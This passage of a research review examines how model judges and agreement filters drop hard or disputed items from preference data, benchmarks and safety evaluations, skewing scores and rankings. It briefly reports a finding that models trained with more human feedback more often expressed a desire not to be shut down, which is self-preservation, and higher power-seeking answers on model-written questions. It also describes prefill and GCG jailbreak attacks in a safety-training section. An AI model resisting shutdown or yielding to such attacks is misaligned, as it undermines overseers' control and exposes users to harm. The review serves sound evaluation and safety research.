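| Mistral 7B | 12.5% | 28.9% | 16.4 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 25.3% | 9.8 | 6.7 |

These are big gains for a method that only removes data. Part of the improvement comes from longer responses, which judges tend to favour, but most of it remains after adjusting for length.

Wrong labels don't seem to explain most of the harm from the difficult pairs. Gao and colleagues sorted a cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs by difficulty and flipped the labels of the hardest 40%. If most of those labels had been wrong, flipping them should have helped, but performance still dropped when training reached them. The result rules out nearly all the hard pairs being mislabelled, but many still could have been. If half the labels were wrong, flipping all of them would break as many as it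 fixed. A more selective test flipped only the UltraFeedback labels that conflicted with a separate reward model, and the win rates in the table rose by just 0.6 and 0.4 points. That gain could understate the effect of wrong labels if the reward model missed most of them.

Gao and colleagues conclude that difficult pairs exceed what a model can learn. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on increasing shares of the cleaner dataset, adding the easiest pairs first. The best share was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for the one with 14 billion. Three sizes from one family can't establish a general law, but it makes sense that larger models can use more of the difficult pairs. A filter tuned on a small model may therefore discard pairs that a larger one could use. A 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse when its data was ordered by a 3-billion-parameter model's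 losses than when it was ordered by its own.

### The case for choosing them

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend almost the opposite. They use a DPO-trained model to compute the gap *Δ* for every pair, then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They base this on the weights in DPO training, which give a pair with a gap near zero more influence than one the model already ranks with confidence.

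However, the method ranks pairs by the signed gap, starting with the most negative. A negative gap means that the selecting model rates the rejected response above the chosen one. If more than a tenth of the pairs have negative gaps, the method selects only pairs whose labels conflict with the selecting model's ratings. An agreement filter would be most likely to discard these same pairs. Some will be valid and hard, and others will be mislabelled.

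Qi and colleagues tested this selection on four datasets. One test used RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Training on the hardest tenth of the data gave the best results on RewardBench's safety questions every time.

| Training data | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | Selective DPO, 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 80.6 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 79.1 |
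| Skywork | 84.5 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 80.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 73.8 | 75.4 | 74.2 |
| RLHFlow | 82.2 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 80.8 |

This is some of the best evidence that discarding disputed pairs could make a model less safe. But the comparison isn't quite fair to Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues ran it with half of the data and found that it does worse when it keeps only the very easiest pairs. Qi and colleagues also describe its selection rule differently than Gao and colleagues do, so they may have tested a different version.

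In the DPO experiments, training on the hardest tenth of preference pairs gave a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than training on the full data in all four cases. A random tenth also beat the full data in three of the four, so these gains are weak evidence that difficulty matters. The hardest tenth beat a random tenth by only 0.8 to 2.0 points.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, side with Gao and colleagues. They tracked each pair's loss over the course of reward-model training and sorted the pairs into three groups. Robust pairs had a consistently low loss, non-robust pairs a high one, and ambiguous pairs a loss that varied widely, with predictions close to chance. The ambiguous group included pairs that people also found difficult. The team then trained reward models on each group and used them to train language models, whose responses GPT-4 compared with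 reference responses. These are the results on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF:

| Reward model's training data | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust pairs | 64.3% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| All pairs | 40.3% | 39.0% | 20.7% |
| Non-robust pairs | 34.0% | 46.0% | 20.0% |
| Ambiguous pairs | 23.3% | 58.7% | 18.0% |

Training the reward model on robust pairs led to far more wins over the reference than training it only on ambiguous pairs, which supports filtering even for safety data. But the model lost to the reference about as often in both cases, so the extra wins mostly replaced ties. If the losses include the dangerous responses, filtering did little to prevent them.

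Zhang and colleagues built on these results with collaborative reward modelling, which trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model selects the 70% to 80% of pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them. With the original HH-RLHF data, this method scored 77.6% on RewardBench, compared with 71.2% for a single model that filtered its own data and 73.7% for one that saw the same easy-to-hard ordering with no filter. Self-filtering can therefore be worse than no filtering, probably because the model keeps the pairs that fit its existing mistakes.

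They also tested how well the method finds wrong labels by flipping 40% of the labels at random. Of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, 83% had flipped labels. Dropping these high-loss pairs would remove most of the errors but only about 11% of the unflipped pairs. Random flips are probably easier to detect than natural mistakes, though, because they affect obvious pairs as often as subtle ones.

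The three methods differ in nearly every choice that could affect the result:

| | Selective DPO | Implicit reward gap | Collaborative reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of difficulty | Loss on unseen pairs | Gap from an existing DPO model | Loss from a second reward model during training |
| Pairs it favours | Easiest 50% of UltraFeedback | Hardest 10% | Easiest 70–80% of each batch |
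| Models trained | Language models, 3B–14B | Reward model, 2B; language model, 8B | Mostly 3B reward models, some up to 8B |
| Safety test | None | RewardBench safety questions | Harmlessness win rates |

A pair that is too hard for a model with little preference training may be manageable for one that has finished it, so which pairs count as hard depends on the model's stage of training. The number of disputed pairs also matters, since a small set can be useful but half a dataset is too much. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) takes a third approach, keeping the ambiguous pairs but changing how the model trains on them.

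### Do better averages mean safer models?

Selective DPO has the largest gains of these methods, but they were measured on general instructions. If 2% of the prompts in such a test were borderline requests, a model that failed all of them would lose at most 2 points, and a gain of 10 or 16 points on the other prompts would hide that loss. Evidence that easy examples can teach a model to answer hard science questions doesn't establish that they can teach it to handle borderline requests, because people disguise some harmful requests to get past the model and have no reason to disguise science questions.

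Kumar and colleagues show how far an average score can diverge from behaviour under attack. They trained models on the same cleaned pairs of safe and unsafe responses in different orders. They counted a pair as hard if the untrained model's own response was closer to the unsafe response than to the safe one. The models lacked their original safety training, so they had to learn to refuse from these pairs. In the table for Qwen3 8B, accuracy is the share of held-out pairs from the same dataset that the model ranked correctly. The other columns show how often the model gave harmful responses on three safety benchmarks and how often two attacks succeeded. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of a harmful response for the model to continue. GCG adds an optimised string of text to the request.

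| Order of training | Accuracy | Harmful responses | Prefill attack | GCG attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.1% | 38.1% | 60.0% | 31.6% |
| Easy to hard | 86.3% | 34.5% | 59.3% | 29.4% |
| Gradually widening pool | 86.0% | 18.8% | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Three stages | 89.2% | 34.1% | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Three stages, each with a widening pool | 88.8% | 13.3% | 23.5% | 13.4% |

The method with the highest accuracy gave harmful responses more than twice as often as the method with the second-highest accuracy, and did worst against GCG attacks. The widening pool had the lowest accuracy but the second-lowest rate of harmful responses. A developer who chose among these models by accuracy alone would pick a less safe one.

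This experiment doesn't test filtering, because every version kept the hard pairs. A brief search found no study that trained models on the same safety data with and without the examples judges had rejected, then compared them on disguised or adversarial requests. *Suan* (2026) presents a safety training method that needs no filtering, but leaves resistance to jailbreaks to future work. It also reports that standard methods often make models refuse too much, though Kumar and colleagues found almost no excessive refusal after ordinary DPO on their cleaned pairs.

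Their other results do suggest that missing examples could matter. Categories of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together accounted for 39% of the test prompts. After ordinary DPO, the models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of the test prompts in those categories, compared with 16.5% in the better-covered ones. For fraud, which made up 2.5% of the training prompts, the rate was 36.2%. But coverage can't be the whole explanation, since the rarest category, child sexual abuse, produced no harmful responses.

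The team also removed a random half of the training pairs at each level of difficulty, then trained with the best method in the table. Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 84.4%, while its average rate of harmful responses on the three benchmarks rose from 4% to 46%. Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful responses rose only from 11% to 12%. These were single training runs, and the pairs were removed at random, whereas a judge would remove mostly disputed pairs.

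## Do filtered test sets make models look better than they are?

Removing hard questions from a test directly changes the score, which is an average over the questions that remain, whereas removing hard examples from training data does harm only if the model needed them. The test score can be too high even when all the remaining questions are valid. In the invented pool of 1,000 questions, for example, filtering added almost 12 points to one model's score.

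Let *a* be the probability that a filter keeps a given valid question, and *s* the probability that the tested model answers it correctly. The filter then changes the model's expected score on valid questions by about

*Cov(a, s) / A*

where *A* is the average of *a*, and the covariance measures how far *a* and *s* rise and fall together. The score goes up if the filter tends to keep the questions that the model gets right. To find the change in the gap between two models, replace *s* with the difference between their chances of success. A filter can therefore raise every score by ten points and leave the ranking alone, provided that the questions it discards are about equally hard for all the models.

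Developers also read a model's individual failures to find out what it can't do. A question that every model gets wrong is valuable for this, and an agreement filter is very likely to remove it.

### Keeping the most obvious statements

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, wanted to know which personality traits, opinions and goals a chatbot would express. They made 133 of their 154 datasets as follows:

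1. They described a kind of person, such as someone who is agreeable, and asked a chatbot for statements that this person would agree with and others would not. They drew 5,000 samples, plus another 5,000 of statements that the person would disagree with.
2. They asked whether the person would agree with each statement, and had a preference model score the replies "agree" and "disagree". (A preference model is a type of reward model.) The two scores gave a probability that the intended label was right.
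3. For each label, they kept the 500 statements with the highest probability. If the preference model favoured the intended label for fewer than 500, they kept only those.
4. They turned each remaining statement into a yes-or-no question about whether the tested model would say it.

This is a strict agreement filter, since it discards at least nine statements in ten. The two models were also closely related, because the preference model supplied the rewards for training the chatbot that wrote the statements.

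Three crowdworkers then checked each question in a sample. By majority vote, 95.5% had the correct label and 94.5% were unambiguous. The workers also said that most examples tested strong versions of the behaviour and that quality was lower on complex topics.

The selection partly explains the high label accuracy. Labels that are obvious to the preference model are usually obvious to people too, so keeping the statements with the most certain labels also makes people agree with the labels more often. The 95.5% figure doesn't measure how many correctly labeled statements the filter discarded. If only half of the 5,000 statements had the right label, the filter would have kept about 478 of those 2,500 and discarded the other 81%.

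The cap of 500 probably matters more than the check. Drawing 500 statements at random from all that passed would have let in more errors, but also more borderline cases. With a fixed cap, generating more statements makes the test narrower, because the top 500 of 50,000 would be more clear-cut than the top 500 of 5,000. The filter may not be the only cause of the strong statements, since prompting for statements that other people would disagree with already makes extreme ones more likely.

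The score in a test like this is the share of a model's answers that match the behaviour being tested, not the share that are correct. One question tests whether the model would say that hurting some people is necessary to achieve more significant goals for society. A model could reject that and still accept smaller harms, so a test full of strong statements might miss a mild tendency. The test did detect some tendencies. For example, Perez and colleagues found that more training on human feedback made models more likely to express a desire not to be shut down.

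Another part of the collection, multiple-choice questions about risks from advanced AI, contains both human-written and model-written questions. A 2024 audit compared the two in 16 categories. The share of answers that matched the risky behaviour differed between the two by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. The largest gap was on power-seeking, where Claude 3 Haiku looked much worse on the model-written questions, choosing the power-seeking answer for 88% of them and 25% of the human-written ones.

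The filter may have contributed little to these gaps. When the auditors had a newer model regenerate the questions using topics from the human-written set, the average gaps shrank to 2 or 3 points. They did not shrink as much without the topics. The regeneration changed several things at once, so it can't show what caused the original gaps, but differences in topic and generator could account for most of them.

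### Valid but easier

Gill and colleagues compared human-written and generated questions that have right answers. They used two reading tests, DROP, which requires counting, arithmetic or comparison, and CondaQA, which requires working out what follows from a negated statement. GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight questions for each passage, a language model checked them in further calls, and the first question to pass every check went into the set. For DROP, the checks covered whether a question needed complex reasoning, combined several questions in one, or relied on outside knowledge. Better prompts and more checks raised the share of valid DROP questions from 25% in a small early sample to 88.7% in a later sample of 100. The final share for CondaQA was 72.8%.

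To compare difficulty, they used only generated questions that one of the researchers judged valid and at least two of three people answered the same way. The table shows F1 scores for DROP and accuracy for CondaQA. A CondaQA bundle asks the same question about four versions of a passage, and a model must get all four right.

| Model | DROP, human | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | Bundles, human | Bundles, generated |
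|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 | 37.2 | 47.7 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 38.6 |

All five models scored higher on the generated versions of the single questions, although Llama's gain on CondaQA was tiny. But on the bundles, Llama scored much lower on the generated versions, and Qwen slightly lower.

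The models ranked in the same order on both versions of DROP. On CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last to first on single questions, and Llama went from first to last on bundles. But the generated version of CondaQA had only 59 single questions and 44 bundles, so a few answers could change the ranking.

The DROP scores probably exaggerate how much easier the generated questions are. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the small human-written sample but 83.1 on a larger sample of 1,000 questions from the same test, close to its 84.8 on the generated version. Gill and colleagues ruled out a bug but didn't fully explain why the small sample was so hard. DROP's original question writers also had to write questions that an older model couldn't answer, a requirement the generated version didn't have.

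Gill and colleagues' procedure broke the writing of questions into small steps and checked each one. This made the questions more valid, but they leave open whether it also made them easier for a model to solve. The comparison can't show whether it did, because the two sets of questions differ in who wrote them as well as in how they were checked. The rule that two of three people had to agree may also have removed some hard questions, and it applied only to the generated ones.

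*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that model judges mark down hard questions. The team had the model Qwen-Plus score problems from the human-written MATH test on whether they were well defined and had the right answer. They assumed that every problem deserved full marks, but the harder ones scored lower. Harder problems tended to be longer and led the judge to write longer analyses, which apparently gave it more chances to make a mistake. Once the team controlled for the length of the analysis, difficulty no longer had a significant effect. A developer who discards every problem below a certain score, without adjusting for length, would therefore lose a larger share of the hard problems than of the easy ones.

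However, measured difficulty can also fall after checking because the labels have improved. Yuan and colleagues built a question generator and measured how often models failed on its hardest mathematics questions. The error rate fell from 62.8% to 55.7% when the generator started checking each step of its work, and to 51.5% when it also reconsidered any answer that conflicted with its own majority vote. The team suggests that wrong labels had inflated the earlier error rates, which is plausible because the judge's scores for correctness rose sharply at the same time. Steering the generator towards harder questions then raised the error rate to 76.8%, about the same as for the hardest human-written questions, though correctness fell somewhat.

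### Changing only the filter

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) avoids most of these problems by filtering existing tests in which people had already judged every item. Each item is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, of which one is meant to be acceptable. A language model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. About 20 people judged each of the 348 English pairs, and 12 native speakers judged each of the 1,693 pairs in Quebec French.

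The main filter used Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rated every sentence from 1 to 5 without seeing the other sentence in its pair. The filter rejected a pair if the acceptable sentence didn't get the higher rating. Tang and Qu then scored ten open models with 1.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. They fixed the analysis in advance and later repeated it on 756 Dutch pairs. In the table, a pair is valid if human judgements favoured the intended sentence.

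| | English | Quebec French | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid pairs | 329 | 1,581 | 718 |
| Valid pairs discarded | 23 (7%) | 341 (22%) | 50 (7%) |
| Extra difficulty of the discarded valid pairs | 15.7 points | 19.1 points | 13.4 points |
| Other pairs discarded | 8 of 19 | 85 of 112 | 19 of 38 |
| Average score compared with human filtering | 0.0 | +3.4 | +0.1 |

In all three languages, the valid pairs the filter discarded were much harder for the tested models than those it kept. For English and French combined, the filter raised the average score by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random had no effect.

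Part of that rise was legitimate, because the filter also removed pairs whose labels people rejected, and a model shouldn't lose marks on those. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images, calls questions "pseudo-hard" when models fail them because the question or the scoring is faulty. Removing such questions makes a score more accurate as well as higher. It is therefore fairer to compare the model-filtered test with one filtered by human judgements, and in French, scores were still 3.4 points higher on the model-filtered test.

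Two effects account for that figure. Discarding 22% of the valid pairs, on which scores are 19.1 points lower than on the rest, raises the average score on valid pairs by 4.1 points. The filter also kept 27 pairs that people rejected, and these lower the score slightly.

For English and Dutch, the two kinds of filtering gave almost the same average, even though the filter discarded valid pairs and kept at least half of the pairs that people rejected. By the same arithmetic, discarding those valid pairs would on its own have raised scores by about a point. Keeping rejected pairs lowers scores, so the two errors seem to have cancelled out. An accurate average therefore doesn't show that a filter kept the right questions.

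Tang and Qu tested whether disagreement from any judge, human or model, marks hard pairs, and found that it partly does. Valid pairs that a single human judge rejected were 13.7 points harder than the rest. The gap was 5 to 19 points larger for each of the seven model-based filters they had planned in advance. When they instead showed the models the intended label and asked whether native speakers would agree, the gap was close to that of a single human judge.

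In one French pair about a painter's materials, 11 of the 12 native speakers preferred "matériaux" to "médiums", but all seven filters rejected the pair and only two of the ten tested models preferred "matériaux". The filters and the tested models probably share this error because they learned the same preference from similar text, although the study didn't test that explanation.

The study also shows that validating models can agree with people on most labels and still miss most of the ones people reject. When the models had to choose the more natural sentence in each English pair, they agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose labels people rejected, while a single person caught 47%. Only 5.5% of the labels were in dispute, so a validator that approved every label would also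 have agreed with people about 94% of the time.

The tested models were small, and grammar is an unusual subject because native speakers can settle what is valid. But *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a test about time series, contains similar evidence. Five other models all scored 5 to 29 points higher on questions that Qwen 2.5 Omni had answered correctly than on questions it had got wrong, so a filter that kept only the questions Qwen answered correctly would have raised all their scores. However, some of the questions Qwen got wrong may have been faulty.

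### Do the rankings change?

Filtering barely changed the ranking of the ten models in the English and French tests. At most 2 of the 45 pairs of models swapped places, because the discarded test items were hard for all the models.

The *CaTS-Bench* results show how filtering can change what a test measures without changing how models rank. InternVL 2.5 was the best of the five models on the questions Qwen answered correctly, with 72%, and the worst on the questions Qwen got wrong, with 43%. SmolVLM scored 53% and 48%. If the 7,000 questions in the published hard set are all the ones Qwen missed, they make up 18% of the full test. Dropping them would raise InternVL's score by about 5 points and SmolVLM's by about 1, and the order of the five models would stay the same. InternVL's lead over SmolVLM would grow from about 15 points to 19, and the filtered results would not show that InternVL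 did worse than SmolVLM on the questions Qwen missed.

A ranking is easier to distort when one of the ranked models did the filtering. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied this for filters that remove questions too many models answer correctly, the reverse of an agreement filter. Suppose a filter keeps a question if fewer than four of eight models solve it, and exactly three of the other seven do. The filter then keeps the question if the eighth model fails it and removes the question if that model solves it. The eighth model's part in the filtering can therefore lower its score on the final test but never raise it.

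In simulations with archived results, this lowered a model's score on a coding benchmark by 4.07 points with a panel of eight and by 0.39 points with a panel of 96. About a third of the loss remained when the model answered in another prompt format that had not been used in the vote. An agreement filter reverses the rule, so by the same logic a model's vote can only help it. A developer who filters a test with one model and then includes that model in the ranking gives it an advantage, although its size can't be determined from Li's figures.

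Li also checked whether models changed order on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test whose developers had removed questions that most of eight models could answer. On the original questions they kept, 261 of 2,775 pairs of models changed order, compared with 16 to 39 on random subsets of the same size. Most of these changes involved models that scored close to chance. Among models clearly above chance, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than random selection would produce.

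The exceptions mostly involved models related to the ones used for filtering. When Li added models descended from members of the filtering panel, 36 changes in order were too large to attribute to chance. In every case, the model that fell behind descended from Llama 2 models, which had cast four of the panel's eight votes. MMLU-Pro's developers also reviewed the questions after filtering, so the votes may not be the only cause.

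*FIGS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots give in to users' pressure, notes that its selection favoured scenarios that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fails, so that model's failure rate may be somewhat too high compared with other models'. The choice of filter can also change which questions end up in a test. *DRBENCHER* (2026), which generates research questions for agents, kept the generated questions fixed and replaced the model that selected the difficult ones. The new filter passed 78.8% of the questions that the original had kept, so about a fifth of the test depended on which model did the filtering.

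### Building hard questions from easy parts

Checking questions with models doesn't have to produce an easy test. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, present a method called CHASE that checks the parts of a question instead of the whole. For mathematics, it works like this:

1. The method starts with a simple problem, such as one whose answer is that Jack has 4 pens.
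2. A model writes a continuation in which Jill has three times as many pens as Jack, and asks how many she has.
3. Two other models answer this short continuation. If either fails to get 12, the method discards the continuation and tries another.
4. If both succeed, the method joins the two parts without stating that Jack has 4 pens, and the longer problem becomes the starting point for the next continuation.

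The finished problems need between two and eight steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will solve an eight-step problem only 66% of the time. A round trip on finished problems would then reject about a third of the valid eight-step ones. Checking one step at a time avoids that loss because no checking model has to solve the whole problem.

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 65.4% on the 500 CHASE mathematics problems, the highest of 15 models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2%, although models of its class reach 85% to 90% on the grade-school tests that supplied the starting problems. Patel and colleagues also asked a model directly for harder problems. Of 100 problems produced this way, 34 had errors. Three leading models scored 83% to 89% on these problems, compared with 60% to 65% on the CHASE problems. The higher scores are all multiples of 1/63, so the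 team probably left the faulty problems out.

CHASE's difficulty comes partly from its construction and partly from the removal of many questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer. In a second test, about long documents, GPT-4o-mini tried 1,000 questions twice each, and CHASE discarded half of those the model got right both times. This left 671 questions, which implies that GPT-4o-mini got about two-thirds of the original 1,000 right both times. The comparison with direct prompting is still fair, because CHASE removed the same proportion of easy problems from the directly prompted data.

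The mathematics problems are hard because they are long chains of easy steps. The steps are easy because a continuation enters the test only if both checking models get it right. A model that handles long chains well but fails on a single difficult idea would look better on this test than it should. People didn't check every problem, so some of the models' failures may come from errors in the test.

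### Scenarios that a judge discards

Many newer tests of behaviour place a model in a generated scenario and record what it does. Bloom, a tool from Anthropic, runs a model through many such scenarios, and a judge scores how strongly the tested behaviour appears. Bloom's main result is the share of runs where the score passes a threshold.

Developers often have a model judge filter scenarios before using them in a test. *The Shadow Self* (2026), which tests whether agents do harm without any harmful instruction, kept only scenarios that a judge passed on all five of its criteria. If the criteria are independent, the probabilities multiply, so a subtle scenario with an 85% chance of passing each one would pass all five only 44% of the time.

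It is unclear whether such a filter makes models look safer. One criterion is that the agent must have some means of causing harm. A judge could overlook an indirect means and discard the scenario, so the test would miss less obvious kinds of failure. But another criterion is realism. A model may behave better when it recognises a scenario as artificial, so removing unrealistic scenarios could increase the measured rate of bad behaviour.

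Some developers do consider the risk of rejecting good scenarios. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which covers emotional support, describes a filter with two independent judges, meant to reduce wrong rejections. The paper reports how often the judges agree on what to reject, but if they share a blind spot, they will also agree on wrong rejections.

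Human review often starts only after the filter has run. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a set of safety scenarios for agents, two annotators rated 160 generated scenarios for realism, correct risk labels and tool quality. All 160 had already passed the filter, so the review didn't cover the discarded ones.

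## How reliable are safety judges on the cases they dispute?

Some published accuracy figures for judges leave out the cases on which the judge gave inconsistent verdicts, much as the *ForesightSafety-SAGE* review left out the discarded scenarios.

To validate a judge, developers have people label a sample of its cases and count how often the labels match. They usually also compare the people with each other to set a standard for the judge. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in reasoning models, had two judges and three people score the same 80 samples from 1 to 5. The judges gave exactly the same score as a person 84.7% of the time for the models' reasoning and 86.7% for their final responses, at least as often as people matched each other. But 80 samples are too few to show much about disputed cases. If a tenth of them were disputed, a judge could get all eight wrong and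 still agree with people 90% of the time.

### Dropping the difficult votes

The best-known validation of a model judge concerned helpfulness rather than safety, but it shows how much the treatment of ties matters. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected six models' answers to 80 open-ended questions. People and GPT-4 picked the better of two answers or called a tie. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and if its verdict changed with the order, the researchers counted it as a tie. They also tested judges against votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models.

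| Who is compared | Agreement, all votes | Agreement, ties and changed verdicts dropped | Votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% | 859 of 1,343 |
| Two people, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% | 479 of 721 |
| GPT-4 and a person, Arena | 64% | 87% | 1,944 of 3,066 |
| Claude v1 and a person, Arena | 53% | 84% | 1,475 of 3,062 |

The MT-Bench rows cover the first question in each conversation. The often-quoted 85% agreement applies to only 64% of those votes. Agreement rises partly because random choices agree a third of the time with three options and half the time with two. But if we rescale the figures so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, agreement still rises from 0.49 to 0.70.

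GPT-4 and people agreed on about 886 of all 1,343 votes and about 730 of the 859 that remained, so they agreed on about 156 of the 484 dropped votes, or 32%. By the same arithmetic, two people agreed on about 27% of the votes dropped from the comparison between people. GPT-4 was therefore no worse than a person on the close cases, which supports Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But the 85% agreement on the remaining votes greatly overstates how often GPT-4 would agree with a person about an arbitrary pair.

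Dropping votes can also hide differences between judges. Claude v1 was 11 points behind GPT-4 on all the Arena votes but only 3 points behind once ties were removed. It was much more sensitive to the order of the answers, so more of its verdicts counted as ties and were removed.

Some researchers count ties as agreement instead, which can raise the figure even more. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged six sets of paired interviews and gave the same verdict 30.5% to 76.5% of the time, depending on the set. When a tie from either judge counted as agreement, the range rose to 86.5% to 99%.

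A judge that rarely calls a tie can contradict people more often. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries. It matched more of people's clear preferences than a method that scored answers on the facts they contained, but it also chose the answer people had rejected more often (1,102 times, against 817).

When a panel of judges votes, the difficult cases are the ones on which they disagree. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), five models voted on whether responses to harmful requests in text, images and sound were harmful. They agreed unanimously on 65.8% of responses, and split 4–1 on 22.6% and 3–2 on 11.6%. The team sent the 3–2 splits to human reviewers. This is a sensible use of limited human time, but it can't catch mistakes that all five models share.

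In a separate check on 500 responses, the panel's majority agreed with the majority of three people on whether a response was harmful 89.6% of the time. If 11.6% of these panel votes were also 3–2 splits, and the panel matched the human majority on 60% of them, leaving out the splits would raise the reported agreement to 93.5% without any improvement in the judges.

### Where two judges differ

Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran safety tests on 26 small language models, none with more than 4 billion parameters. A judge labelled each response harmful, safe or ambiguous. For 16 of the models, they compared the labels of two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. These are the counts for HarmBench:

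| | Llama: harmful | Llama: ambiguous | Llama: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: harmful | 234 | 196 | 2 |
| GPT-4o: ambiguous | 502 | 2,594 | 437 |
| GPT-4o: safe | 261 | 233 | 1,941 |

The judges agreed on 75% of the 6,400 responses. They directly contradicted each other on 4%, and on the other 21% only one of them chose "ambiguous".

The contradiction rate was only 4%, but nearly all the contradictions went the same way. Llama labelled 261 responses harmful that GPT-4o labelled safe, and the reverse happened only twice. In total, Llama labelled 997 responses harmful and GPT-4o labelled 432. Of the 1,195 that at least one judge labelled harmful, they agreed on 234, or 20%. Most of their agreement was on responses that both labelled ambiguous or safe. No person labelled these responses, so we can't tell which judge was more accurate.

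The ambiguous label also made the rankings unstable. Shaik and colleagues tried counting ambiguous responses as harmful, as safe or as something in between, and also tried leaving them out. Across these options, a model's rank among the 16 models on HarmBench varied by an average of 7.44 places with GPT-4o's labels and 4.50 with Llama's.

Many of the responses were ambiguous because a small model had written something incoherent or irrelevant that neither complied with the request nor refused it. Larger models' responses were labeled ambiguous much less often on another benchmark, so their rankings are probably more stable. Judges also don't always differ mainly over ambiguity. On Simple Safety Tests, which has 100 short and plainly dangerous prompts, the same two judges contradicted each other on 11% of responses and differed over ambiguity on 8%. Ranks on that benchmark varied by only about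 one place.

Other studies find more disagreement on unclear cases. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and human annotators was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for tricky or ambiguous prompts. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of BeaverTails samples, and that even models from the same family disagreed.

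### Clear cases that flip

Developers could discard disputed cases without losing many clear ones if judges wavered only on ambiguous cases. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether they do by rewording a safety policy without changing its meaning. They used records of software agents' actions from ASSEBench, a benchmark in which each record has one human label under a strict standard and another under a lenient one. They counted a record as ambiguous if the two labels differed. Only about 10% of the records were ambiguous, so they chose 150 ambiguous records and 150 clear ones to have enough of each for a comparison.

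The rewrites changed the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms or moved the exceptions to the front, and three annotators confirmed that the meaning stayed the same. Judges sometimes change their verdict on repeated runs of the same prompt, so Weng and colleagues subtracted the rate of such changes. The table shows the share of verdicts that flipped beyond this baseline.

| Judge | Clear records | Ambiguous records |
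|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.5% | 25.9% |

Gemini's figures are high because they count unreadable replies as flips. Without those, its figure for clear records is about 6.5%.

Ambiguity made little difference to any of the judges. If these rates hold for all of ASSEBench, where nine in ten records are clear, clear records would account for 86% to 91% of the extra flips. A filter that discarded records because rewording changed the verdict would therefore remove mostly clear ones. It would also remove some records because of run-to-run variation, which may affect ambiguous records more.

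When a judge gives two different verdicts on a clear record, one of them must be wrong, and it may be the original one. Weng and colleagues describe a record in which an agent correctly refused a plainly illegal request. Under the original policy, the judge called the record unsafe every time, which was wrong by that description. It called the record safe when the policy listed the exceptions first.

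A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its verdict in 6.3% of comparisons between identical runs, and rewording caused no extra flips. The 31% of its flips that occurred on clear records with equivalent rewrites therefore probably reflect ordinary variation more than sensitivity to wording.

### Unsettled or missed?

Judges may disagree on a case because it has no settled answer or because one of them misses the right answer. Forcing a label onto the first kind of case creates false certainty, and discarding the second kind hides a weakness in the judge. Disagreement between judges doesn't show which kind a case is, so finding out requires asking people.

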